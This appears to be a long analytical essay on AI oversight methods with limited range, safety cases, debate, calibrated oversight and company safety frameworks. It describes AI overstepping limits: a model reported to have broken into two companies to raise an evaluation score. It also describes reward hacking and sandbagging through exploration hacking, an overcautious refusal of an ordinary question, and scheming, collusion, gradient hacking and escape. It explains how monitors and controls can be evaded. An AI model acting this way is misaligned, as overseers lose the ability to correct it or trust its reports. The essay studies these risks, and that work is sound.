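Irving describes three ways to learn about AI systems that do not exist yet. Developers can study the most capable models they have, design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later, or analyse a mathematical model of the future system. He says the leading companies mainly do the first, which gives the most realistic evidence but only about systems that people can still largely supervise.

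One small experiment is to weaken the overseer on purpose. Researchers keep the AI system the same but give its reviewers less time, fewer tools or an older AI assistant, much as sandwiching uses non-experts in place of experts. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 96% of serious flaws when their assistant is one generation older than the system, 93% when it is two generations older, 88% when it is three and 52% when it is four. The company then has reason to think its method fails at a gap of four generations, and it can plan to keep the gap smaller than that.

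These invented figures would be weaker evidence about a future system whose ideas are new to everyone. An old assistant may struggle with a concept that its reviewers can look up in a textbook, but no textbook would cover a superhuman system's discoveries. A four-generation gap today might also be easier to bridge than a one-generation gap in the future.

The test also has to include training. In the best-of-n example, the same judge looks excellent when choosing among 10 answers and poor when choosing among 60,000. A reviewer who does well on a fixed set of reports might do badly once a system has practised against that reviewer thousands of times. Researchers can allow for this by optimising harder against the overseer in the experiment than they intend to in real training, and noting where quality starts to fall. To measure quality, they need tasks with known answers or a better judge.

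Planted flaws test reviewers more directly. A company mixes reports containing known flaws with ordinary ones and counts how many of the known flaws the reviewers find. If they find all of 300 planted flaws, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of flaws of the same kind. This result doesn't cover kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant. For example, no one would have planted a test file with a revealing name before hearing of one. Asking AI systems to plant the flaws would widen the range, but only to flaws that those systems can produce and don't withhold.

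Researchers can also plant flaws in the judge. Yang and colleagues' system, CHERRL, gives an AI judge known biases and then tries to detect when the model in training starts to exploit them. This tests whether the detection method works. Anthropic used a deliberately spoiled model to check its alignment tests in a similar way, and found that tests without a visible grader missed some problems.

During real training, a company can also keep a much better judge in reserve, as Yang's team did. If this judge costs 20 times as much as the everyday judge and examines 1% of the outputs, it adds 20% to the cost of checking. For the most important outputs, the better judge could be a team of experts with a week to spend on each. This should reveal when the everyday judge has passed its limit, as long as the better judge has not passed its own.

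All these tests give stronger evidence that a method fails than that it works. If reviewers miss half the planted errors at some capability gap, the method's limit is below that gap, at least for errors of that kind. Even if they catch every planted error, the limit may be lower than it seems, because real errors may be different or the system may have held back during the test. Developers can reduce the risk of a system holding back by making tests resemble ordinary work, but a pass is weaker evidence when the system is better at spotting the remaining differences.

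## How can a method with a limit support a decision to deploy?

Tests with planted flaws and weakened reviewers can show a company roughly where its oversight method fails, but the company still has to decide whether to use a particular AI system. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power justify such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated context.

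A method with a limit can be enough because the case for deployment only has to hold in the stated context. A company that wants its generation-3 system to write internal reports has to show that its reviewers can oversee the system on those reports for as long as it plans to use it, but not that they could oversee generation 10.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer estimates the probability that its AI will cause a catastrophe in a given setting during a fixed period, called the deployment window, and shows that this probability is below a threshold such as 0.1%. To extend the window, the developer needs a new assessment. The argument covers every copy of the model, the software that monitors those copies and the people who review flagged outputs, so a developer that changes its monitor has to revise the argument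 even if the model stays the same.

### Arguments that expire

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, and expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more powerful:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | How growing capability undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards | The system becomes able to do the dangerous task |
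| Control | The system couldn't get past the safeguards | The system finds attacks that the testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably won't | People can no longer tell good behaviour from bad |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe | The advisers become too capable for people to verify that they are trustworthy |

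For an inability argument, testers choose tasks that a system would need to master before it could do serious harm, and then train the system to do them. If it still fails, they conclude that it can't do the harm either. A control argument relies on safeguards, and testers look for the best way around them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this kind of argument only works if the testers' best attack is at least as good as the system's own. That assumption is hard to defend for manipulation once a system is about as capable as human experts.

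An argument that a system is trustworthy has to account for rare inputs that make an otherwise well-behaved system misbehave. If one input in a million does this, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing them all, but a service that handles 100 million requests would receive about 100.

Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example safety arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful AI. None gets the top rating on all three. A developer who relies on an oversight method with a limit is therefore in the same position as one who relies on any other known argument, and has to say where the argument stops applying.

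An oversight method can serve as a safeguard in a control argument if reviewers use it to block harmful outputs. It can also support a trustworthiness argument by providing the training signal that makes the system behave well. The second use is more ambitious, and debate is a detailed example of it.

### A research agent trained by debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out how a developer might argue that a slightly superhuman research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. They call the argument a sketch because some of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

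The agent works on research questions such as how a coding tool should store its context. In 2025, a person would have needed 5 to 15 days for each, not counting the time experiments take to run. The company excludes questions that depend on value judgements. It uses two copies of the system, one that discusses research with staff but can't run code, and another that works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the second copy a question, let it work for about 12 hours, take out a research paper and reset the datacentre.

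The agent could do harm by sabotaging research, hiding malicious code in outputs that leave the datacentre, or escaping. Buhl and colleagues analyse only research sabotage, such as faking data or designing a misleading experiment. They argue that the agent has learned to play debate well, and that an agent that plays well answers correctly in all but a small share of cases. They also argue that this share will not grow during deployment and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

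Training should bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could earn more by changing how it plays. If rewards stop rising, the debaters seem to have settled into a way of playing, but it might not be close to an equilibrium. A debater could deliberately avoid trying a strong counterargument to keep it hidden from people, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and on a graph of rewards it would look just like successful training.

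Buhl and colleagues therefore assume exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

There is no answer key for checking debate's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges rule on every branch. Running M would take far too much computation. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M is usually right.

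The second assumption is that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, because debate will depart from M if a debater can win with one. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent them, but that protocol works only for stable arguments. It also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might define a word differently in different subclaims, as in the human debate about an iceberg. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

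The third assumption is that the human input is good and the judges share no strong biases. A model that imitates the judges must also do so accurately, but it could misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the agent. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how often people judge correctly, though the results might not carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked. The team expects this assumption to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

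Training continues while the company uses the agent, to keep it correct. Debates assess every answer and action, and developers regularly update the model with the results, so the agent has the same incentive to be right as it did in training. The finished paper gets a more extensive check. A version of the model trained to find faults debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate adds little if the debates all miss the same faults.

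The last claim is that the company can tolerate the remaining errors. Because this depends on the setting, it is the main reason debate doesn't have to be perfect.

### Where "slightly superhuman" enters

Buhl and colleagues rely twice on the assumption that the agent is not *extremely* superhuman. First, they use it to rule out gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training process to steer the result. No amount of extra training would help against a system that could do this, because the system would control what it learned. Second, they use it to argue that the setting limits what the agent can do. The copy that talks to staff can influence the world only by persuading them, and the copy sealed in a datacentre can do so only through its papers or by breaking out. These limits would seriously restrict a slightly superhuman system, but it is much less clear that they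 would restrict an extremely superhuman one.

The argument about the simulated judge has a less obvious limit. The team suggests showing that the judge isn't misrepresenting people by testing whether it is capable of deception at all, but leaves open whether a sufficiently capable judge would pass. A developer who upgraded the judge to keep pace with a stronger agent might therefore be unable to use this part of the argument.

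Training during use could also make the agent more capable, which might give it new and more harmful options. The agent could then move outside the range that the safety case covers without any new release, so the developer would have to repeat its capability tests during the deployment window.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Theorists have since published a proof for prover-estimator debate, but it doesn't supply exploration guarantees or good human judges. Their sketch is more useful as a list of what a developer would have to establish, and nothing on that list requires debate to work on a system of unlimited capability.

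### What makes a setting low-stakes

A setting is low-stakes if a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage before developers correct the system. Buhl and colleagues take the definition from a 2021 essay by Christiano and state it with three quantities. The largest loss from any single decision is ρ. The number of decisions before the next retraining is k, and the total number of decisions is T. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to

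ρk√T

The number of decisions grows faster than its square root, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working and learning. But debate doesn't give a perfect signal. If a share ε′ of decisions remains wrong even after training, the bound becomes proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T

Suppose that a bad decision wastes at most one day of work, developers retrain after every 10 decisions, and 1% of decisions stay wrong. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bound gives:

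| Decisions (T) | Days lost while learning (ρk√T) | Days lost to remaining errors (ρε′T) | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.01 days |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 days |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 days |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 days |

For 100 decisions the bound is useless, because no decision can waste more than a day anyway. Over a long period, the average loss approaches 1% of a day, and only a better training signal could lower it further.

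The same error rate can be acceptable or disastrous depending on ρ. If the agent gives 1,000 answers and 1% are wrong, about ten will mislead someone. If each wrong answer takes at most three days to discover and redo, the company loses at most about a month of work, while the other 990 answers save it years.

If any wrong answer would do irreversible harm, all 1,000 must be right. With a 1% error rate, the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the company would need an error rate of about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing at least about three million answers and finding no errors. Retraining wouldn't help, because the harm would come before the correction.

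Even one irreversible decision among 1,000 recoverable ones is a problem. If errors fell at random, that decision would go wrong 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% threshold. But a scheming system would choose where to make its errors, and if it could get away with ten, it might use one of them on the irreversible decision. An average error rate gives no protection against this, so the developer has to keep irreversible decisions out of the system's reach.

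Buhl and colleagues allow for scheming by assuming that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. They argue that successful sabotage would take several bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in each 12-hour run, and each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage takes 10 bad actions, the chance that a run contains enough is about one in 25,000. If it takes only 3, the chance is about one in three.

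The small probability adds up when the company repeats the run. Two runs a day for a year would bring the chance of at least one success to about 3%. If the company accepts a total risk of 0.1%, it can do about 25 runs, less than two weeks' work, before it needs a stronger argument. These figures are invented, but they show why a safety case should include the length of the deployment.

Errors may also not be independent. A company that finds 1% of actions bad over 50 runs might have had 49 clean runs and one in which half the actions were bad. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because they would reason alike.

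They do not expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to operate in low-stakes settings. They hope that early systems, used carefully, could do the alignment research needed for later ones. A limited method would then support a decision to use the research agent, but not to give a much stronger successor control of something people couldn't repair.

### Becoming more cautious after each mistake

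Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present a way to control the rate of bad outcomes while a system is in use, without first proving anything about its training. In their method, calibrated collective oversight, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, U, for how much it wants to take it. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weaker overseers also score every action. The penalty for an action, Δ, is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of

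U − λΔ

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the agent scores a software change at 10 and doing nothing at 2, and the overseers' penalty for the change is 4. With λ = 1, the change scores 6 and goes ahead. With λ = 3, it scores −2 and the system does nothing. If the penalty were only 0.5, the change would score 8.5 with λ = 3 and still go ahead.

After each action, someone observes the loss, ℓ, which runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst outcome. The method then updates λ:

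new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 5% and η = 0.5, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.475 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.025. So it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the added caution from one bad outcome.

These updates lead to the guarantee. Adding them up over T actions shows that the average loss equals

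α + (final λ − initial λ) ÷ (ηT)

As long as λ can't grow forever, the second term shrinks towards zero. If λ starts at 0 and all harm stops once λ reaches 10, λ can never go above about 10.5. The average loss is then at most about 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, where it substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target.

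The guarantee doesn't depend on how capable the agent is compared with its overseers. If the overseers can't tell good actions from bad ones, λ rises until the system chooses the default most of the time. The company then gets less useful work, because the system passes up good actions along with bad ones, but the system is no less safe.

But this only works under conditions that a very capable agent could undermine. A safe default always has to be available, and it may not be for a system defending a network during an attack. At least one overseer has to score each harmful action differently from the default, since otherwise the penalty is zero and no value of λ will block the action. Someone also has to observe each loss. If a company notices only half of harmful outcomes, the method will hold the noticed rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. A harm that nobody notices even makes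 the system less cautious. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, so it is only suitable for low-stakes settings.

### Writing the limit into the decision

Both debate and calibrated oversight can justify using a system only while certain conditions hold, so the decision has to include those conditions. Take the company whose panels of specialists reviewed AI-written safety reports reliably up to generation 3 and then failed at generation 4. A decision to rely on those panels might include:

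| Condition | How the company checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system is no more capable than generation 3 | Capability tests before release and every month afterwards | The company stops using the system until it has a new argument |
| Panels catch at least 90% of serious flaws | Planted flaws in ordinary batches of reports | The company reviews recent approvals again |
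| The company can reverse any decision based on a report | Staff record what each report will influence | A separate group with more time takes over the decision |

The capability threshold should be lower than the method's estimated limit, because both the estimate and the tests can be wrong. If a company waited for its panels to fail before acting, it would already have approved bad reports.

When generation 4 arrives, the company can reuse the structure of the old argument but not its conclusion. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For example, test environments that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep investigating after approval and withdraw approval if the argument no longer holds. They also recommend that reviewers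 consider the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

### OpenAI's stages and thresholds

OpenAI's rules contain both kinds of trigger: capability thresholds and changes in how it uses a model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. According to the *Preparedness Framework* itself, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

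In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. The company then extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra that involved tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI tightened the rules while the evidence was still preliminary, which is how a threshold with a safety margin should work.

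The following month, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review the documents, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines cover only training.

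*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers the rest of a model's life. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to outsiders. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model from the internet. After the first review, employees can give the model access to the internet, Slack and internal code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes, so the company relies more on the model's alignment.

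In Clymer's terms, OpenAI relies less on control arguments and more on trustworthiness arguments as a model gains access, even if its capability stays the same. Buhl's research agent remains sealed off while the company uses it. A debate safety case written for that agent would not cover an employee's assistant with access to Slack and the company's code, because a few bad actions by the assistant could do much more damage.

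### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer in form to a traditional safety case. It bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If, for example, these phrases meant 1% and 60%, the remaining risk would be at most 0.4%, which is lower than either claim could establish alone but still above Clymer's example threshold of 0.1%.

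Anthropic also makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from its internal use of AI. Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on the same distinction. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Either would undermine the argument even if the tests were done correctly.

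Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. If new model generations arrived every month, several could appear between two reports, so Anthropic would have to catch any important change in its separate review before internal deployment.

Clubic also describes a failure in the August report that was unrelated to misalignment. For eleven months, a technical setting switched off the filters for biological weapons on platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated Claude's answers. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". A safety case that assumed working filters would have been wrong for those platforms, even if the filters had performed well in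 tests.

It is less clear what happens when Anthropic can't make its case. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance. If he is right, Anthropic would consider that failure when deciding whether to deploy, but could still go ahead.

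Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind committed, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, to producing safety cases for future systems that cross capability thresholds. This fits the company's plan to prepare only for the next several scales of AI, since it has to show at each threshold that its methods still work.

### Who checks the argument?

Developers write their own safety cases, so outside assessors have begun to examine the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will investigate whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can bring out this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Six people will work on this inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good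 Evaluators*.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the access much weaker than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz adds that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This omission is serious for a method with a limit, because the argument for using such a method depends on the company keeping to the stated conditions.

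### Thresholds for harm and limits of oversight

Most of these capability thresholds measure what harm a model could do, whereas an oversight method's limit depends on whether people can still judge the model's work. A model could become much better at writing persuasive but mistaken research without getting any better at hacking or designing weapons. It would then exceed the reviewers' limit without crossing a threshold in either area.

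OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, comes closer to setting a threshold for oversight itself. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

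NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests for deciding when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't measure how good a model is at evading oversight. Engels and colleagues found that this skill and general ability can rise at quite different rates, so two models with the same perplexity might need very different safeguards. Developers would have to measure how often their monitors catch each model instead of inferring it from perplexity.

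## How do methods with a limit compare with the alternatives?

If a company's reviewers can no longer judge its newest system, the company could wait for a better oversight method, test the system directly, train it to behave well unsupervised, examine its internal workings, or hold off building anything more capable. These approaches support different claims, and most have limits of their own.

| Approach | What it can establish | When the claim stops holding | Main cost |
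|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight with a limit | The system's work is good enough to use | Above the method's limit | Expert time and AI help for each judgement |
| Waiting for a method with no limit | People can trust the work of any system, if someone finds such a method | Never, in principle | A delay of unknown length |
| Capability tests | The system can't do a particular kind of harm | When it becomes able to do it | New tests for each model, which can be dangerous to run |
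| Behavioural tests and automated audits | The system behaves well in the situations tested | When it can tell tests from real use | Low, because AI models can run them |
| Character training | The system tries to do right even where nobody can check | Unknown | Changes to training that developers already do |
| Interpretability | What is going on inside the system, whatever it writes | When people can't recognise its concepts | Research, and extra computing for every output |
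| Slowing or stopping | Nobody has built the more dangerous system yet | When any capable developer carries on | Lost benefits, and agreement between rivals |

Under any of these approaches, containment and monitoring can reduce the harm a system does if the claim turns out to be false.

### Waiting for a method with no limit

Nobody yet has an oversight method that scales indefinitely. The theorems about debate rest on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold in real training, so anyone who chooses to wait for a better method needs some idea of who is looking for one and how long they might take.

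Irving co-founded Resolution to look for it. In its launch announcement, Resolution criticises the leading companies' methods as mostly reactive, and says they work but give no principled insight into whether or when they will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to have reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to situations they don't.

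One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can.

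Even if this works, the assumptions could fit real systems less well as those systems improve. The programme might therefore greatly raise an oversight method's limit, or show where the limit is, without removing it.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would begin with six areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, philosophy, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of how agents reason and act). The areas are meant to fill one another's gaps. For example, debate is useless if training in practice never reaches its safe equilibrium. Learning theory might show which equilibria training does reach. That would be close to the exploration guarantee missing from the safety case sketch for debate.

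Resolution identifies no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it relies on pursuing several. Resolution gives no percentages, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. If each of the six areas had a 10% chance of producing something decisive within three years, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 47%. But the areas share one large risk, which is that superintelligence arrives too soon for any of them to matter. If the chance of that is 50%, the figure falls to 23%.

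Resolution's funding is small by the industry's standards. The funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Anthropic raised about 500 times the full grant when it went public in November 2026.

Time is much scarcer. A researcher joining the organisation writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. Waiting is a real alternative only if development slows in the meantime. If one company waits alone, its rivals will deploy stronger systems using the limited oversight methods they already have, or none.

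If Resolution fails and finds only obstacles, those obstacles could still be useful as evidence for slowing down. Resolution gives this as one reason for staying outside the AI companies, since speaking out about the obstacles would be easier from outside.

### Testing the system directly

A capability test doesn't require anyone to trust the system's work. If a model has every chance to break into a well-defended network and can't, its intentions hardly matter for that danger. But this argument no longer holds once the model succeeds, and in cybersecurity it largely no longer holds for the leading models, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

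Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to predict. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI model, acting on its own, broke into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A developer therefore needs good containment before it can safely test a strong model's capabilities.

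A company that relies on a limited oversight method still needs capability tests to check that a new system is no stronger than the systems its reviewers can oversee. A test that a model passes easily can't rule out harm, but harder tests of the same kind can show how the model compares with its predecessor.

In behavioural tests and automated audits, unlike in oversight of research, the verdict can be easy to reach even when the system is far more capable than the judge. An auditor who couldn't follow a model's new proof could still see that the model deleted a log or claimed to have run a test it never ran. Audits might therefore keep working at capability levels where reviewers can no longer follow a technical report.

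Audits only sample behaviour, so a model that recognises an audit can behave differently elsewhere. The encouraging audit results that Leike cites for recent Claude models have this problem. But earlier in 2026, Leike himself said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Models have since surpassed people in parts of mathematics, so some of the harder evidence he was waiting for may arrive soon.

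### Training for good character

The leading companies combine several of these approaches with close monitoring. Irving said in his June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that the parts depend on one another. Models increasingly help supervise their own training, and character training is supposed to make them do so in good faith.

Irving explained the role of character with a thought experiment. If developers could send a perfectly aligned superintelligence back in time to supervise the training of every earlier model, today's algorithms might be good enough. In reality, the weaker model has to guide the stronger one, so the method works only if the first models are close enough to good that each generation corrects more faults than it adds.

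A small difference in this correction can compound over generations. If each generation leaves its successor with 20% less of some fault than it had itself, about a third of the fault remains after five generations, whereas if each leaves 20% more, the fault grows to about two and a half times its original size. A developer that measures only one generation might struggle to tell these cases apart, especially if it uses the same models to measure.

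Companies also disagree about what to teach their models. According to Irving, Anthropic explains values to its models and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI has used many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Neither company can yet know which approach would hold up better in a superintelligence.

If good character did carry over, it would have no obvious upper limit, because it wouldn't depend on anyone understanding the system's work. There is some evidence that changing one of a model's traits shifts others too. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without saying so, it also began to express admiration for dictators. OpenAI found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Irving's explanation is that models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together in people.

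This could be very good news, since developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. But the links can also have side effects. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that training models to be consistent could accidentally make their written reasoning less readable. A lighter kind of training, which only matched overall statistics between different modes of behaviour, avoided the problem. Irving also expects the links to change as AI approaches superintelligence, because what goes together in people may not go together in a system far beyond them.

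His doubts are about generalisation. He mentions the Sparrow model, which avoided racism in factual answers but not in poems, and Claude Fable, a recent and much more capable model. When he asked Claude Fable an ordinary question about his rental contract, it refused as though he were planning a cyberattack. That mistake was harmless, but it shows that even one of the best models available applied a rule in situations its designers didn't intend.

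Even so, character training can't replace oversight as a source of evidence. It may make a system trustworthy, but people would learn this only through tests, audits or judgements of the system's work, all of which have limits.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a neural network's internal activity to try to work out what the network is doing. This could help where oversight fails, because reviewers who can't find the flaw in an argument might still discover that the model that wrote it represents the conclusion as false.

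OpenAI already uses a simple version. According to Help Net Security, its monitoring includes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Reading internal activity takes little enough computation to do at every step of a model's work, which human reviewers could not do.

The difficulty is interpreting the activity. Developers usually train a classifier on examples they can label, such as known cases of deception. As with ARC's reporter, they can't use such examples to tell whether the classifier detects deception in general or only the kinds people recognise.

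Volume is a problem too. Suppose a company's models produce 10 billion tokens a day and the classifier gives one false alarm per million tokens. That makes 10,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 830 hours to investigate at five minutes each. AI systems will have to do most of this work, and someone will have to oversee them.

Interpretability could extend an oversight method's range by giving the judge a second kind of evidence, but it alone doesn't yet support a claim that a system is safe.

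### How much risk lies inside the range?

None of the alternatives clearly removes the need for oversight methods with a limited range. These methods may still have little value, because their value depends on how much of the danger comes from systems they can handle.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, roughly guesses that perhaps a third of the risk comes from AI systems that scheme before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He attributes the rest to later systems, more capable than those to which people would ideally have handed over the work.

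Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 3%, made up of 1 percentage point from the early period and 2 from the later one. A limited method that removed 80% of the early risk would leave 0.2 points of it. The total would fall to 2.2%, a cut of about 27%. What happens to the later risk matters more:

| Effect on the later risk | Early risk | Later risk | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method at all | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | – |
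| Unchanged | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | −27% |
| Falls by 40% because early systems do useful safety research | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | −53% |
| Rises by 40% because developers go further, faster | 0.2% | 2.8% | 3.0% | None |

A 40% change in the later risk is enough to double or cancel the benefit, depending on its direction. Adding the two risks is accurate only when both are small. If the total were 30% with the same split, removing 80% of the early risk would cut the total by only about 21%, because the later danger would still occur in some of the cases where the early one was avoided.

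The 80% is generous, because Greenblatt's first third concerns schemers, and better judgement of their work is only part of what would stop them. But a method that still works on slightly superhuman systems would also cover some of the later period. Nobody, including Greenblatt, has measured any of these shares.

Despite the handover's larger share, he thinks the safety community should currently put about one and a half times as much effort into early schemers, because he finds it significantly harder to do work that specifically improves the handover. Another researcher replied that there is plenty to try on the handover, though clear successes are hard to achieve and the work overlaps with making AI more capable.

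### Useful time or encouragement to race?

The best case for limited methods is that they let developers proceed in steps instead of making a single dangerous leap. Developers can learn from each system about the next, and use it to do research. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve safeguards incrementally along with their models. Greenblatt said in the same article that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that a lot starts to break down once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

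A limited method also lets careful developers keep building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company sets an example and its rivals copy it. For instance, job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. A company that refused to build anything until it had a method with no limit would lose most of this influence.

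Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race towards better practice. If the best practice is still inadequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade.

Limited methods could encourage racing. A method that works up to generation 5 makes generations 4 and 5 profitable, and those profits pay for generation 6. It may also persuade people that the problem is nearly solved. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job because he thinks present strategies will be enough, so he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. That was sensible if he is right, but if the methods break down at higher levels, their early success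 will have drawn people away from the unsolved part of the problem.

A limited method could add to the later risk if developers would otherwise have stopped before building the stronger system, because it may remove their reason for stopping. If they would have built that system anyway, the method doesn't add to the risk and probably helps.

Recent behaviour suggests that most developers would carry on. Greenblatt expected companies not to deploy models that obviously cheated on their tasks, because he thought the fault would be easy to train away, but he now says he was wrong. Irving similarly observes that companies have tried very hard to get rid of reward hacking and still find it in the models they release. Developers have carried on despite known faults, which weakens the argument that they carry on because they have good methods. It also gives less reason to expect them to stop when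 a method reaches its limit.

### What stopping has looked like so far

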